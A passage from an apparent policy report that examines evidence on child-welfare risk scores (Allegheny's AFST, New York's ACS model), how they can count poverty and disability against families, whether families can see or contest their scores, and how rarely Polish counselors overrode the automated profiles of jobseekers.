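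Eiermann's comparison is also more vulnerable than a trial to other changes that coincided with a tool's arrival. He adjusted for poverty, funding and workload, and checked for a sudden change around the adoption date. He left out counties that never adopted a tool because he thought they differed too much from the adopters to be a fair comparison. The effect of a new policy introduced with the tool could still be mistaken for an effect of the score.

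### Why the results differ

The studies tested different ways of using a score, and their authors had different ties to the tools:

| Study | When staff saw the score | What a high score required | Main measure | Authors' ties to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?* | Screening, before the team's discussion | Nothing | Hospital visits | Did not build it, but its developers ran the random assignment |
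| Baron and colleagues | Investigation | Supervisors kept their discretion | Removals, services and later referrals | Did not build it |
| Douglas County trial | Screening, after the team had formed a view | Nothing | Screening decisions | Did not build it |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening, mornings only | Staff kept their discretion | Screening decisions and type of assessment | Vaithianathan leads work on such tools |
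| Eiermann | Investigation | Often an extra review | Confirmed maltreatment | Did not build them |

Researchers' ties to the tools don't explain the pattern well. Vaithianathan co-wrote one of the least favorable studies, and the two most favorable came from researchers who did not build the tools they tested. Still, the developers' role in the Colorado trial is a reason for another team to repeat it and control the random assignment itself, particularly after the errors in the first trial.

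When teams see the score may matter more. Douglas County's teams opened it only after reaching a view. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before they talked, when it could still influence which questions they asked. The score may therefore be much less beneficial if teams form a view first. An agency could test this by randomly varying when teams see the score and comparing children's later injuries.

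None of the screening studies in the table tested a default like Allegheny's. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that under the newer AFST, children had a lower risk of another episode with the agency within 180 days, but the county's other policy changes make it hard to attribute this to the score or the default. In Colorado, children became safer even though investigations did not increase at the highest scores, where a default is meant to increase them.

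Some advocates claim much more than this evidence supports. FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a paper by a think tank that favors predictive models, associates Los Angeles County's model with a 23 percent reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. A web version of the paper gives that figure for Allegheny County instead. Even if one version is right, the model may not have caused the reduction, because deaths and near-deaths are so rare that their number can change sharply from year to year without any change in policy. To credit the model, researchers would need to know what happened over the same period to similar children whose caseworkers had no score.

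## Do scores count poverty and disability against families, and do screeners correct for it?

Some families score higher on the AFST because they used public services that a better-off family would have bought privately. An audit led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a critic of these tools, found that a record of public mental health care or addiction treatment could add up to three points to a child's score. Screeners say they sometimes adjust for this, but the best measurements of their overrides concern race, not poverty or disability.

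### How a record of public care stands in for poverty

A proxy is a variable that indicates something else because the two tend to occur together. A family's income can affect its score even if the model has no income data, because many of the records the model uses exist mostly for people with little money.

Suppose the mother of the hungry seven-year-old in Pittsburgh has depression and sees a therapist at a publicly funded clinic, where her child also gets counseling. Across town, another single mother has the same illness and a child with the same problems, but her employer's insurance pays for private care. The county's Data Warehouse has treatment records for only the first family:

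| | Family using public care | Family using private care |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's depression | Recorded (1) | No record (0) |
| Child's counseling | Recorded (1) | No record (0) |
| Estimated chance of removal | About 16% | 10% |

The last row uses invented numbers. Without these records, the model would give both families a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111). If each record multiplies the odds by 1.3, the first family's odds rise to 0.111 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 0.188, a probability of about 16 percent.

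The second family's zeros mean only that the county has no record, but the model treats them like the zeros of a family with no health problems. The first family may face a needless investigation, which can hurt the child. If the second child is in danger, the low score makes it easier for a screener to miss that danger.

Bruce Noel, who oversaw the county's call screeners, acknowledged in the Pulitzer Center article that "our population is going to garner scores that are higher" than those of groups such as White middle-class people, who have less contact with public systems.

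### What the ACLU audit found

For the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the county gave the auditors about 800 variables on referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. They mainly analyzed the model in use in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1. (The county's evaluators date Version 3 to 2019, so the labels don't match.)

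Three variables in that model came from records of mental health and addiction services: whether the alleged victim had any such history, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent had used the services. The auditors treat these as disability variables because many of the conditions involved count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA).

They then looked for people whose data were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health record. The record added between 0 and 3 points to the score. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, which is high enough for the high-risk protocol. The effect also depends on the variable and the version, since Kawakami and colleagues found that some mental health diagnoses slightly lowered the score.

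Other variables recorded whether someone had ever had contact with a public system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail keeps that record permanently, whatever the charge and even without a conviction. Such a record applied to 65 percent of referred households with a Black member and 40 percent of other households. At least one variable for past eligibility for public benefits applied to 97 percent of households with a Black member and 80 percent of the others. Because so many families have them, the benefits variables can't do much to distinguish between referred families. Their main effect may be to lower the scores of the few families who never needed benefits.

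The way the tool combines children's scores can magnify these effects. The auditors imagine a referral about three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the tool uses the highest score and applies the high-risk protocol. The individual scores of Black and non-Black children had similar distributions, except at 1 and 20. Using the highest score in each household would have made 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher than non-Black households with the same number of children.

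These comparisons are by race, so any conclusion about poverty is an inference. The inference is reasonable because poor families may be more likely to share a home with relatives, and each additional person on a referral increases the chance that an old jail or probation record will appear.

The auditors also rebuilt the model without some of its variables and compared its accuracy, measured by the area under the curve:

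| Variables removed | Accuracy | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | Fell from 0.739 to 0.737 | Over 10% fewer families with a probation record labeled high-risk |
| Behavioral health | Fell by less than 0.01 | Not given |
| All "ever had contact" variables | Fell from 0.739 to 0.737 | Racial gap in recommended investigations, for referrals with five or more people, fell from 17.4 to 15.6 points |
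| All three sets | Fell by less than 0.01 | Not given |

The county could therefore have dropped these variables with almost no loss of accuracy, so keeping them was a policy choice. But the table also suggests that dropping them would have helped less than critics might hope. Accuracy probably held up because other variables, such as earlier referrals, carry much of the same information, and those variables would still count against many of the same families.

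The auditors considered other displays, such as showing only the alleged victim's score. That would hide danger to a sibling, and the developers called the county's choice of which child to label the victim "somewhat arbitrary." Showing every child's score seems better, because the screener would still see the 18 but would know it belonged to the 15-year-old.

### The county's and developers' replies

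The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. The county defended its use of disability data in an Associated Press story carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). It said that the data help predict removal and that it knew of no concerns about these variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback.

Allegheny County had already dropped two kinds of disputed data, public benefits records and most behavioral health fields, from Version 2 of its screening tool. The county said it dropped the benefits data because the records had changed and no longer matched those used for Version 1. The auditors say that only some of the benefits data was removed, and that Version 3 again included mental health diagnoses.

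Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, offered a broader defense in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, saying she knew of no child welfare risk tool, computerized or manual, that ignores parental mental health and substance use. Minnesota's paper form supports her claim, since it gives points for a caregiver's mental health problem and for a child's disability. But a caseworker filling in that form can ask every parent about their health, including those with private therapists, while the AFST has this information only for parents who receive public care.

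The county's claim that disability data are predictive is also weaker than it sounds, because the model predicts removal rather than harm. In *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press investigation published by Youth Today, University of Minnesota expert Traci LaLiberte says that disabled parents are overrepresented in the child welfare system but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often. The article cites a 2012 federal report that found parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. If prejudice caused some of those removals, a model could predict future removals accurately by learning the prejudice.

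In Los Angeles, by contrast, the same developers left out criminal history and ZIP codes after community members raised concerns about racial bias. That model does consider whether a child has had special education services.

### Does poverty data identify real need?

The argument for using these records is that they show which families are struggling. Poverty makes it harder to feed and supervise a child, and a parent who seeks treatment has a problem that may affect the child. The county told the Associated Press that parents with disabilities may need "additional supports and services," and that it counted a federal disability benefit partly because disabled children are more likely to be abused. Wendy Garen, a Los Angeles County commissioner, said of such data that "more is better."

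Eiermann's study of 121 counties provides some evidence for the link with poverty, but the difference was small. A fall of about three percentage points in a county's poverty rate was associated with roughly 1 percent fewer confirmations of maltreatment among investigated children.

Even if the records identify need perfectly, an investigation may not be the right response. An investigator may arrange help for a family that can't afford food, but the visit also carries the threat of removal, which may discourage parents from using services that would help them. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, told the Associated Press that some clients had asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance. In discussion groups in 2022 with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants thought the money spent on predictive models would do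 more good if families received it directly, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

The need argument is therefore better suited to a tool that offers help. Yet the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) excluded predictors available for only some babies, such as Medicaid-funded services, from Hello Baby, its support program for families with newborns. It did so to avoid selecting particular racial groups without good reason. This concern matters more for Hello Baby than for the AFST, because Hello Baby's model scores newborns in general, whereas most families on a hotline referral already have some public record. But the AFST has the same problem, and it can lead to an investigation.

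In 2022, the county was considering adding private insurance data to the AFST. That would reduce the bias in the example of the two mothers by filling in the second mother's zeros. It would also put more families' medical histories into a child protection tool.

### The Hackney family and the federal inquiry

Andrew and Lauren Hackney's case is the best-known complaint that the AFST discriminates against disabled parents. Andrew has borderline intellectual functioning and a cognitive disorder caused by a stroke, and Lauren has a mild intellectual disability and anxiety. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) gives the family's account. In October 2021, the couple took their seven-month-old daughter to a hospital because she was refusing her bottle, and doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition.

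On November 10, the state hotline passed the county a referral saying that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. The lawsuit claims a nurse told the caseworker she would not send the child home with the family because "they all seem to have disabilities." Andrew told the caseworker that he fed the baby twice a day, meaning his own turns. The family says four adults together fed her six to nine times a day, but the caseworker recorded two or three feedings in total. The county took custody on November 18. Doctors later diagnosed the girl with a disorder affecting her sense of taste, and Frank, who represented the couple, said she still struggled to eat in foster care.

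Frank says that when the Hackneys asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." This seems to conflict with Allegheny County's rules, since the county says it does not share the score beyond call screening. The caseworker may have learned of a label anyway or been referring to something else. The county has not disclosed any score for the family.

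A score may have made little difference. A screener would probably have investigated a referral about a malnourished baby whatever the tool displayed, and the referral itself named the parents' disabilities. The family's allegations are stronger evidence that people treated disability as a danger than that the algorithm counted it as a risk.

Frank filed a complaint with the Justice Department in October 2022 on behalf of a client with an intellectual disability, according to Fortune (2023). The ABA Journal reports that she did so for the Hackneys after the department's lawyers contacted her, and that she filed or assisted with complaints for two other families, involving mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. The county said in January 2023 that it had not heard from the department. Frank said the department formally opened an investigation the next month. The department declined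 to comment.

The legal theory is that the ADA bars public agencies from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma who studies the rights of disabled parents, argues that the AFST uses such criteria. The county could answer that a score only informs the decision whether to investigate. I know of no ruling on the question.

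The inquiry's status in 2026 is unclear. NCCPR (2026), the blog of an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, said in April that its author had "no idea" whether the investigation was continuing but doubted that it was. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, the department said in July that it would stop relying on its longstanding guidance against unjustified segregation of disabled people. That suggests weaker enforcement of the ADA in general but is not evidence about Allegheny.

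The Hackneys filed their own lawsuit against the county and several of its staff in early 2024. NCCPR reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss it, which allows the case to proceed but does not establish that the county discriminated. Ward's account of the original complaint doesn't mention the algorithm. The foster parents have since adopted the girl, according to WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station.

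### Do screeners make allowances?

Some Allegheny screeners told Cheng and colleagues, in interviews cited in the ACLU audit, that they sometimes disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's socioeconomic status. In the Douglas County meetings that Wildeman and his co-authors studied, caseworkers discounted old problems and considered what they could reasonably expect of parents facing poverty or mental illness.

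The measured evidence gives less reason to think that screeners correct for inflated scores. Black households in Allegheny more often have jail, probation and benefits records. If screeners were good at spotting scores inflated by such records, they should have closed a larger share of high-scoring referrals for Black children than for White children. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, they closed a slightly smaller share. This test is indirect, because the referrals may have differed in other ways. A better test would compare how often screeners overrode the score for families with and without a public treatment record who had the same score and similar allegations.

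Screeners who tried to correct for poverty or disability would find it hard, because the screen doesn't show which records raised the score. One family may score 18 because of a parent's treatment for depression, and another because of several earlier removals. A screener who suspects that scores are unfair to poor families might discount both scores, which would help the first family but could endanger a child in the second. In its 2024 review, the county promises a training module on the tool and feedback on overrides.

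Screeners may also share the bias. They can read the same jail and treatment records in the Data Warehouse, so a screener alarmed by an old jail term may count it a second time. LaLiberte found that child welfare agencies very rarely require training on disability. NCCPR describes an experiment in which more than 400 caseworkers in Poland read the same facts about a family, told by either a professional or a relative. Those who read the professional's version judged the family more harshly. Hotline workers often hear about families from teachers, nurses and police officers, so the call may not correct a score that is too high.

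Screeners also can't easily correct a score that is too low because a family paid for private care. A screener who sees an old treatment record can decide to ignore it, but the second mother's depression wouldn't appear on the screen or in the Data Warehouse, so the screener would learn of it only if the caller happened to know.

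## Can a family find out its score and challenge it?

Allegheny County doesn't show AFST scores to families or their lawyers. New York City's child welfare agency uses a different model to choose investigations for extra review, and doesn't tell families when theirs is chosen. In both places, parents can contest a removal in court. But parents can't see a score they suspect is wrong, and a caseworker who could override it may never hear about the mistake.

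### From the hotline to family court

Suppose a Pittsburgh screener closes the referral about the hungry seven-year-old. Nobody visits the home, so the mother may never learn that someone reported her, in which case she can't dispute the report. The referral stays in the county's records, however, and could raise the family's score the next time someone calls.

If the screener sends the referral for investigation, the mother will learn what the allegation is at the investigator's first contact, as the federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act requires in states that accept its grants. The investigator can't tell her the score, because the county withholds it from investigators to avoid biasing them (Associated Press, 2017). If the case goes to court, she can have a lawyer, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *A Parent's Handbook* (2022) has a section on the courts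 and representation. But the county did not allow families or their attorneys to know the scores, according to a 2023 article in Fortune. The county's current web page on the tool doesn't describe a way for families to request their scores.

| Stage | What the family learns | Does anyone deciding at this stage see the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline screening | Possibly nothing, if staff close the referral | Yes, screeners and supervisors |
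| Investigation | The allegation | No |
| Family court | The county's evidence | No |

Robin Frank, the lawyer who represented the Hackneys in their disability complaint, told the Associated Press that families should have "all of the information in their file." The county responds that the tool applies only at the start of a case. A judge deciding on a removal should rely on evidence about the child, not on a score, but Frank might still want to know whether the caller's description or old records prompted an investigation.

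The secrecy also makes the tool harder for outsiders to check. In a 2022 story on the website of the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, the Associated Press reported that it could not identify any family the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed.

### The data, the score and the decision

A parent who objects to a score needs a different remedy depending on whether the complaint is that the county's records are wrong, that the model treats accurate records unfairly, or that the county made the wrong decision.

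Errors in records are the easiest to prove. Suppose the county put a referral about another woman with the same name in the file of the seven-year-old's mother. The mother could show that she never lived at the address in the referral, but only if she knew the referral was there. Pennsylvania lets people ask the state to amend or remove a finding that they abused a child, but this helps with only one kind of record, and the AFST also uses jail, probation and treatment records from other agencies.

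The county's record of a call can also be accurate even if the caller, such as an angry relative, invented the accusation, and the model can count that call. Federal law allows agencies to keep unsubstantiated reports in their own files for use in future risk assessments.

Showing families their data would mainly help catch errors that count against them. It might have exposed the software fault that distorted AFST scores for 17 months, since a mother with earlier referrals would know that "earlier referrals: 0" was wrong. But most of the errors lowered scores, so the families affected would have had little reason to report them.

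Families have a harder time contesting the unfair treatment of accurate data. The ACLU audit argues that the AFST leaves families "no meaningful opportunity for recourse" because some of its variables record events that families can never undo. A mother who once spent a night in jail has no error to correct, so she would have to argue that the night should count for less or not at all.

That argument is about policy, which the developers had considerable freedom to set. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they called their threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary" and said they reached it by "trial and error." The auditors point out that such a threshold could determine whether a family's history of public benefits affects its score at all. Still, one family's appeal is a poor way to settle the question, because changing a weight would change the scores of thousands of other families.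 A public audit or hearing would be better. An individual appeal makes more sense when the score doesn't fit the call, for example when a teenager's score of 18 puts a family in the high-risk group although the caller was worried about a five-year-old.

The decision to investigate is the hardest to challenge, because state law gives the county discretion over GPS referrals. A mother could prove that her score should have been 13 instead of 18 without showing that the investigator's visit was unlawful, and the visit would already have happened. She might still persuade the county to close the investigation sooner, or to correct her records before anyone reports her again.

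Secrecy toward families also makes overrides less useful. Screeners can override a score only for reasons they know about, and they usually learn these from the caller or the Data Warehouse. Allegheny workers overrode a high score because the father was in jail, but they could do so only because the screener happened to know where he was. If the screener hadn't known, the mother could have explained, but nobody would have asked her before the decision.

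A county has good reason not to ask parents to check their records before an investigation, because the warning could give a violent parent time to threaten the child or hide evidence. That reason is much weaker once the investigation has ended. The county could then show parents the records it holds about them, remove details that would identify the caller, and correct any errors before they affect another score.

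### New York City's severe-harm model

Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a strongly critical article published in August, describes six algorithms at the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS). The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists the same six. One forecasts caseloads and another groups service providers so that ACS can compare them fairly; neither ranks individual families for attention. The other four help staff choose investigations to review, send specialists to family planning conferences, offer 100 housing vouchers, and identify low-risk families who have received services for a long time.

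The most disputed model selects investigations for quality review, and ACS has used it since May 2018. ACS built it in-house with help from academic consultants after the deaths of two children, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates the chance that ACS will substantiate physical or sexual abuse of each child within the next 24 months. The investigation's score is the highest estimate for any child in it. A quality assurance team reviews about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year, starting with the highest scores. If the reviewers find that an investigator skipped a required step, they contact the field office and make sure someone completes it.

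Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) doesn't tell caseworkers, families or their lawyers when the model flags a case, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told the reporters that nothing in the evidence ACS hands over in court suggests the agency used such a tool.

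Hiding the score from staff guards against automation bias better than Allegheny's high-risk notice does, since staff can't defer to a score they haven't seen. But reviewers can still infer from receiving a case that it ranked highly, and they can't question the ranking because they don't know what produced it.

ACS has reportedly argued that the algorithms need no public oversight because they only rank cases for staff to review. The city similarly states in its report that the model does not support decisions about services or interventions, only about which cases to review. These descriptions understate what can happen to a family. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that a review can lead to further interviews with relatives, referrals to services and consultations with the agency's family court lawyers. A person decides on each step, but might not have considered it if the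 model had ranked the family lower.

In an internal ACS audit obtained by The Markup, the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's older criteria, such as a child being under one year old. But severe harm is so rare that most families the model flags will not experience it. Kaufman said that ACS had not studied how the extra review affects families and that an experiment wasn't feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because other agencies have run randomized trials. ACS could randomly select cases near the cutoff for the extra review and compare what happens to the children in those cases with what happens to the children in the rest.

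### What New York parents can learn about the model

The audit listed 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the siblings' ages, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length in minutes of calls about the child. ACS trained that version on cases from 2013 and 2014. Defector repeats those dates, but they are outdated because ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The model now also scores families in CARES, a separate program that handles a growing share of child protection cases.

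Defector criticizes the city's disclosures for lacking detail about the training data and how staff use the tools. The latest report partly addresses this by giving the years covered, the number of observations and who may see the scores. But it doesn't list the variables, and states only that the model uses ACS's own administrative data, so a parent in Brownsville, one of Brooklyn's poorest neighborhoods, can't tell whether her address still affects her score.

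ACS investigated Jasmine Mitchell, a Brooklyn mother, twice in 2021 and 2022 and deemed both reports unfounded. She blames the first report on an ex-boyfriend and the second on a disgruntled business partner. "I'm still in the database," she told The Markup. If the model counts those calls, correcting the data wouldn't help her, because the calls happened. She would need a rule that limits the effect of unfounded reports on a score.

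### New laws, but no notice yet

On November 25, 2025, the New York City Council passed three bills together called the GUARD Act. They create an office to oversee the city's algorithms, set mandatory standards for fairness testing and transparency, and require the office to publish a list of the AI systems it assesses before use, according to *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). The bill creating the office passed 48 to 0. According to the summary in *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office must give the public a way to complain about a tool and must take corrective action.

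The office was due by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that the budget included $1.4 million for six employees, but that there was no sign the office existed. At the end of August, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the state comptroller had found in a follow-up audit that the city still had no formal process for public concerns about AI. City Hall said work on the office was moving ahead.

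Even a working complaints office would be of limited use to parents who don't know a model has flagged them. The bill's summary doesn't mention any requirement to tell them. A new state law requires government agencies to assess the impact of their automated tools and disclose which ones they use, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). A mother could learn from such a disclosure that ACS has a model, but not what the model predicted about her child.

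The Digital Fairness Act, a state proposal that the New York Civil Liberties Union supports, would go further. The Markup reports that it would require agencies to tell people when an automated tool is used on them and let them contest the decision. Of the New York measures, this comes closest to giving a scored family a right of appeal.

Another proposal doesn't mention algorithms but could help parents. *NYC Council Introduction 466* (2026) would make ACS give parents a form explaining their rights when an investigation begins. The bill was still in committee in May. In *Examining Racial Disparities in New York City's Family Policing System*, Brooklyn Defender Services supports the bill, with amendments, and also asks for timely access to lawyers. A lawyer who joins the case early might help a family more than a copy of its score would, because the lawyer could correct the investigator's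 facts in time to affect the outcome.

### Should agencies disclose scores?

Allegheny's concern about bias is a serious argument for secrecy. If parents had their scores, those with a low score such as 3 would want the judge to know. The county's lawyers would then have reason to bring up high scores such as 19, and a prediction meant for a hotline worker would become evidence about a parent. But this is a stronger argument against using scores in court than against telling families. An agency could disclose a score after the case closes, or show parents the underlying records without the score.

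Parents may also misread the score, for example by taking "20 out of 20" to mean that the county is certain to take their child. A high score could also shame parents or frighten them away from services. Explaining the score would reduce these risks but not remove them. Staff misread the scores too, and agencies respond by promising better training.

Larimer County, Colorado, took a different view in 2022. While testing a model, it planned to share scores with families if it went ahead. Thad Paul, a county manager quoted by KION, wanted to reduce the imbalance of power between families and the agency, and said, "It's their life and their history." The case for disclosure is strongest for the records themselves, because parents can check them. Parents who saw only a score would learn that the county considers them risky but would have nothing specific to correct.

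Research on what parents want is thin and mostly concerns fairness, not notice or appeal. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers while they examined a model's predictions. Participants compared pairs of cases and said whether the model should treat them alike. They then considered three rules:

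- **Unawareness:** the model ignores a characteristic such as race.
- **Statistical parity:** it rates equal shares of each group as high-risk.
- **Equalized odds:** it is equally accurate for each group at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases.

The 12 participants slightly preferred equalized odds, but seldom agreed about which individual cases deserved the same treatment. Their preference may not reflect what most parents think, because the sample was so small. The disagreement is still a reason to let families explain their circumstances, since a single formula is unlikely to seem fair to all of them.

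### Notice and appeal in American and European law

American law gives families more protection against an agency's findings than against its predictions. The federal act that requires agencies to disclose the allegation also requires states to let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, but it gives them no right to see or appeal a risk score.

A 2016 ruling on disability benefits suggests how a constitutional challenge might work. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge in Idaho held that the state's formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets violated due process because its results were unreliable. The judge also required the state to give recipients more help with appeals. A family that faces only an investigation would have a harder case, because the Idaho recipients stood to lose a benefit.

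The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to combine government records and flag people for possible welfare fraud investigations. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life. The court objected that the system was too opaque for anyone to check, and noted that the government had no duty to tell people it had flagged them. Parents flagged by a child welfare model are in much the same position, though a court might accept more secrecy to protect a child than to recover money.

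The European Union's data protection law lets people see and correct their personal data, subject to exceptions. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects, and where it permits them, people can generally ask for a human to step in. In 2023, the EU's highest court held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Litigation over Austria's profiles of jobseekers has raised the same issue.

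Under that test, the more often caseworkers override a score, the harder it is for a family to argue that the score decided its case. An agency could therefore cite its staff's discretion to deny a family these extra protections, even if that family's caseworker simply followed the score.

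## Do employment counselors correct the profiles of jobseekers?

Employment counselors in Poland almost never corrected jobseekers' profiles. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted the country's registered unemployed into three groups with different rights to help. The labor ministry found in 2015 that counselors had changed the result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Austria planned a similar system but never introduced it nationally. Austrian courts spent five years considering whether a counselor's power to depart from a score means that the decision is the counselor's rather than automated.

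### Poland's 24 questions

When the Polish ministry began work on profiling in 2012, more than 2 million people were unemployed and local offices had little to offer them. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent of the unemployed had received a place on an active labor market program, such as training or a subsidized job. The law gave priority to groups at particular risk, but these groups included about 90 percent of the unemployed, so offices largely chose whom to help. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the ministry used profiling to shrink the priority groups and regain control over those choices without spending more.

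The profile came from a questionnaire. The software answered eight of the 24 questions from the office's records, which held details such as age, sex and education. The counselor asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the answers from fixed lists. The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people it treated as less employable. It added the points into two totals, "distance from the labor market" and "readiness" to enter it, multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cutoffs. It then recommended one of three profiles:

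| Profile | Supposed employability | Help available | Planned share, at first and after a 2015 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 20%, then 15% |
| II | Middle | The widest range, including training and subsidized work, if funds allowed | 60%, then 70% |
| III | Lowest | No regular programs, only special or outsourced ones that offices seldom ran | 20%, then 15% |

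The ministry adjusted the formula until it produced roughly the planned shares in pilot data. It did not try to estimate anyone's chance of finding work, so a Polish profile was not a prediction in the way an AFST score is. *Are the algorithms misleading* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) also found that the data about the unemployed were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. In practice, about a third of the unemployed ended up in profile III, well above the planned share. Counselors therefore had good reason to correct the profiles.

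### Six changes in a thousand

The software let counselors change a profile if they typed in a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counselors altered 0.58 percent of all profilings. Because 49.3 percent of counselors had altered at least one, ignorance of the option can't explain much of the low rate. In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people per counselor on average, so at a rate of 0.58 percent, a counselor would have changed one or two profiles in an entire caseload.

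*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), a later study by the same two researchers, gives a higher estimate, "below 4 per cent." The study may cover a different period or set of offices. Even by that estimate, counselors accepted more than 96 per cent of profiles.

Counselors could accept a profile without explanation, but changing one took time and drew attention. The software displayed a warning that it registered every change, and the ministry could inspect the reasons. Counselors had little time to spare. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. The Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog critical of the scheme, gathered statistics from 100 labor offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. One short-staffed office in its research profiled 60 to 70 people a day at about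 seven minutes each, which would fill a seven- or eight-hour day.

It is harder to tell how much counselors simply trusted the computer. An Austrian Academy of Sciences seminar, *Human in the loop*, presented the Polish findings as evidence that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm's advice. But *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same tool, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions. The Polish evidence fits that argument well, because even a counselor who distrusted the profile would have had another person waiting and would have had to write a justification to change it.

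The ministry's handbook also described a rather narrow use for overrides. Counselors could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and "his answers." That would help them catch people who were gaming the questionnaire, but not recognize honest people whom the formula had misjudged.

Counselors may also have seen little benefit in overriding profiles. Moving someone from profile III to profile II only let that person apply for programs that were already short of money. Offices with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, so they had an incentive to choose the people most likely to find work anyway. Niklas concludes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the process became automatic mainly because of how people used it. That seems right, although the ministry had made this by far the easiest way to use it.

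### Choosing the answers instead

Counselors entered most of the answers themselves, so they could get a different profile without overriding the software. Suppose a warehouse worker says he would move abroad for a job if the pay were good enough. The counselor can record that he is ready to go abroad or that he is not ready to do anything. In an invented version of the scoring, profile III begins at 30 points and his other answers add up to 26. Readiness to go abroad adds 2 points, which brings him to 28, while unwillingness adds 8, which brings him to 34 and puts him in profile III. How the counselor interprets his answer decides whether he can apply for training, and neither choice is recorded as an override.

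The fixed lists made some interpretation unavoidable. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work and offered 22 answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Counselors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska of three ways to handle a homeless jobseeker:

- They chose the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition" if employers wanted a residential address.
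- They asked about related problems that did appear on the list, such as poor health.
- They decided that the person belonged in profile III and made sure of that result, whatever the scoring produced.

The third method was an exercise of discretion, but it took help away from someone who may have needed it most. Counselors also skipped questions they thought they could answer themselves. A counselor might infer from several rejected job offers that a person did not want to work, although the person may have had good reasons for refusing or may have changed their mind since.

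The override rate of 0.58 percent therefore understates how much counselors influenced the profiles. The size of the understatement is unknown, because the researchers interviewed counselors about these practices but did not measure how often they occurred. Jobseekers could not easily notice this influence. The ministry advised counselors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from them, and one unemployed man learned that the profiles existed from his interviewer. Jobseekers also could not appeal their profiles.

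### How the Polish scheme ended

The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until an administrative court decided in 2016 that they were public information. Once the rules were published, people could compare the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found large differences between the law and the profiling algorithm. The statute specified only that help should be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for local offices to weigh case by case, but the algorithm replaced that weighing with fixed points. The questionnaire also counted willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness, although Polish labor law requires a written contract. A counselor who set the profile aside after considering someone's circumstances arguably followed the law more closely than one who accepted it.

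In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because the ministry had listed the data for profiling in a regulation, whereas the constitution requires a statute to govern the processing of personal data. The ruling did not depend on whether counselors exercised any real control, and parliament could in principle have answered it by moving the list into the statute. A new government withdrew profiling in 2019.

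### Austria's estimate of job chances

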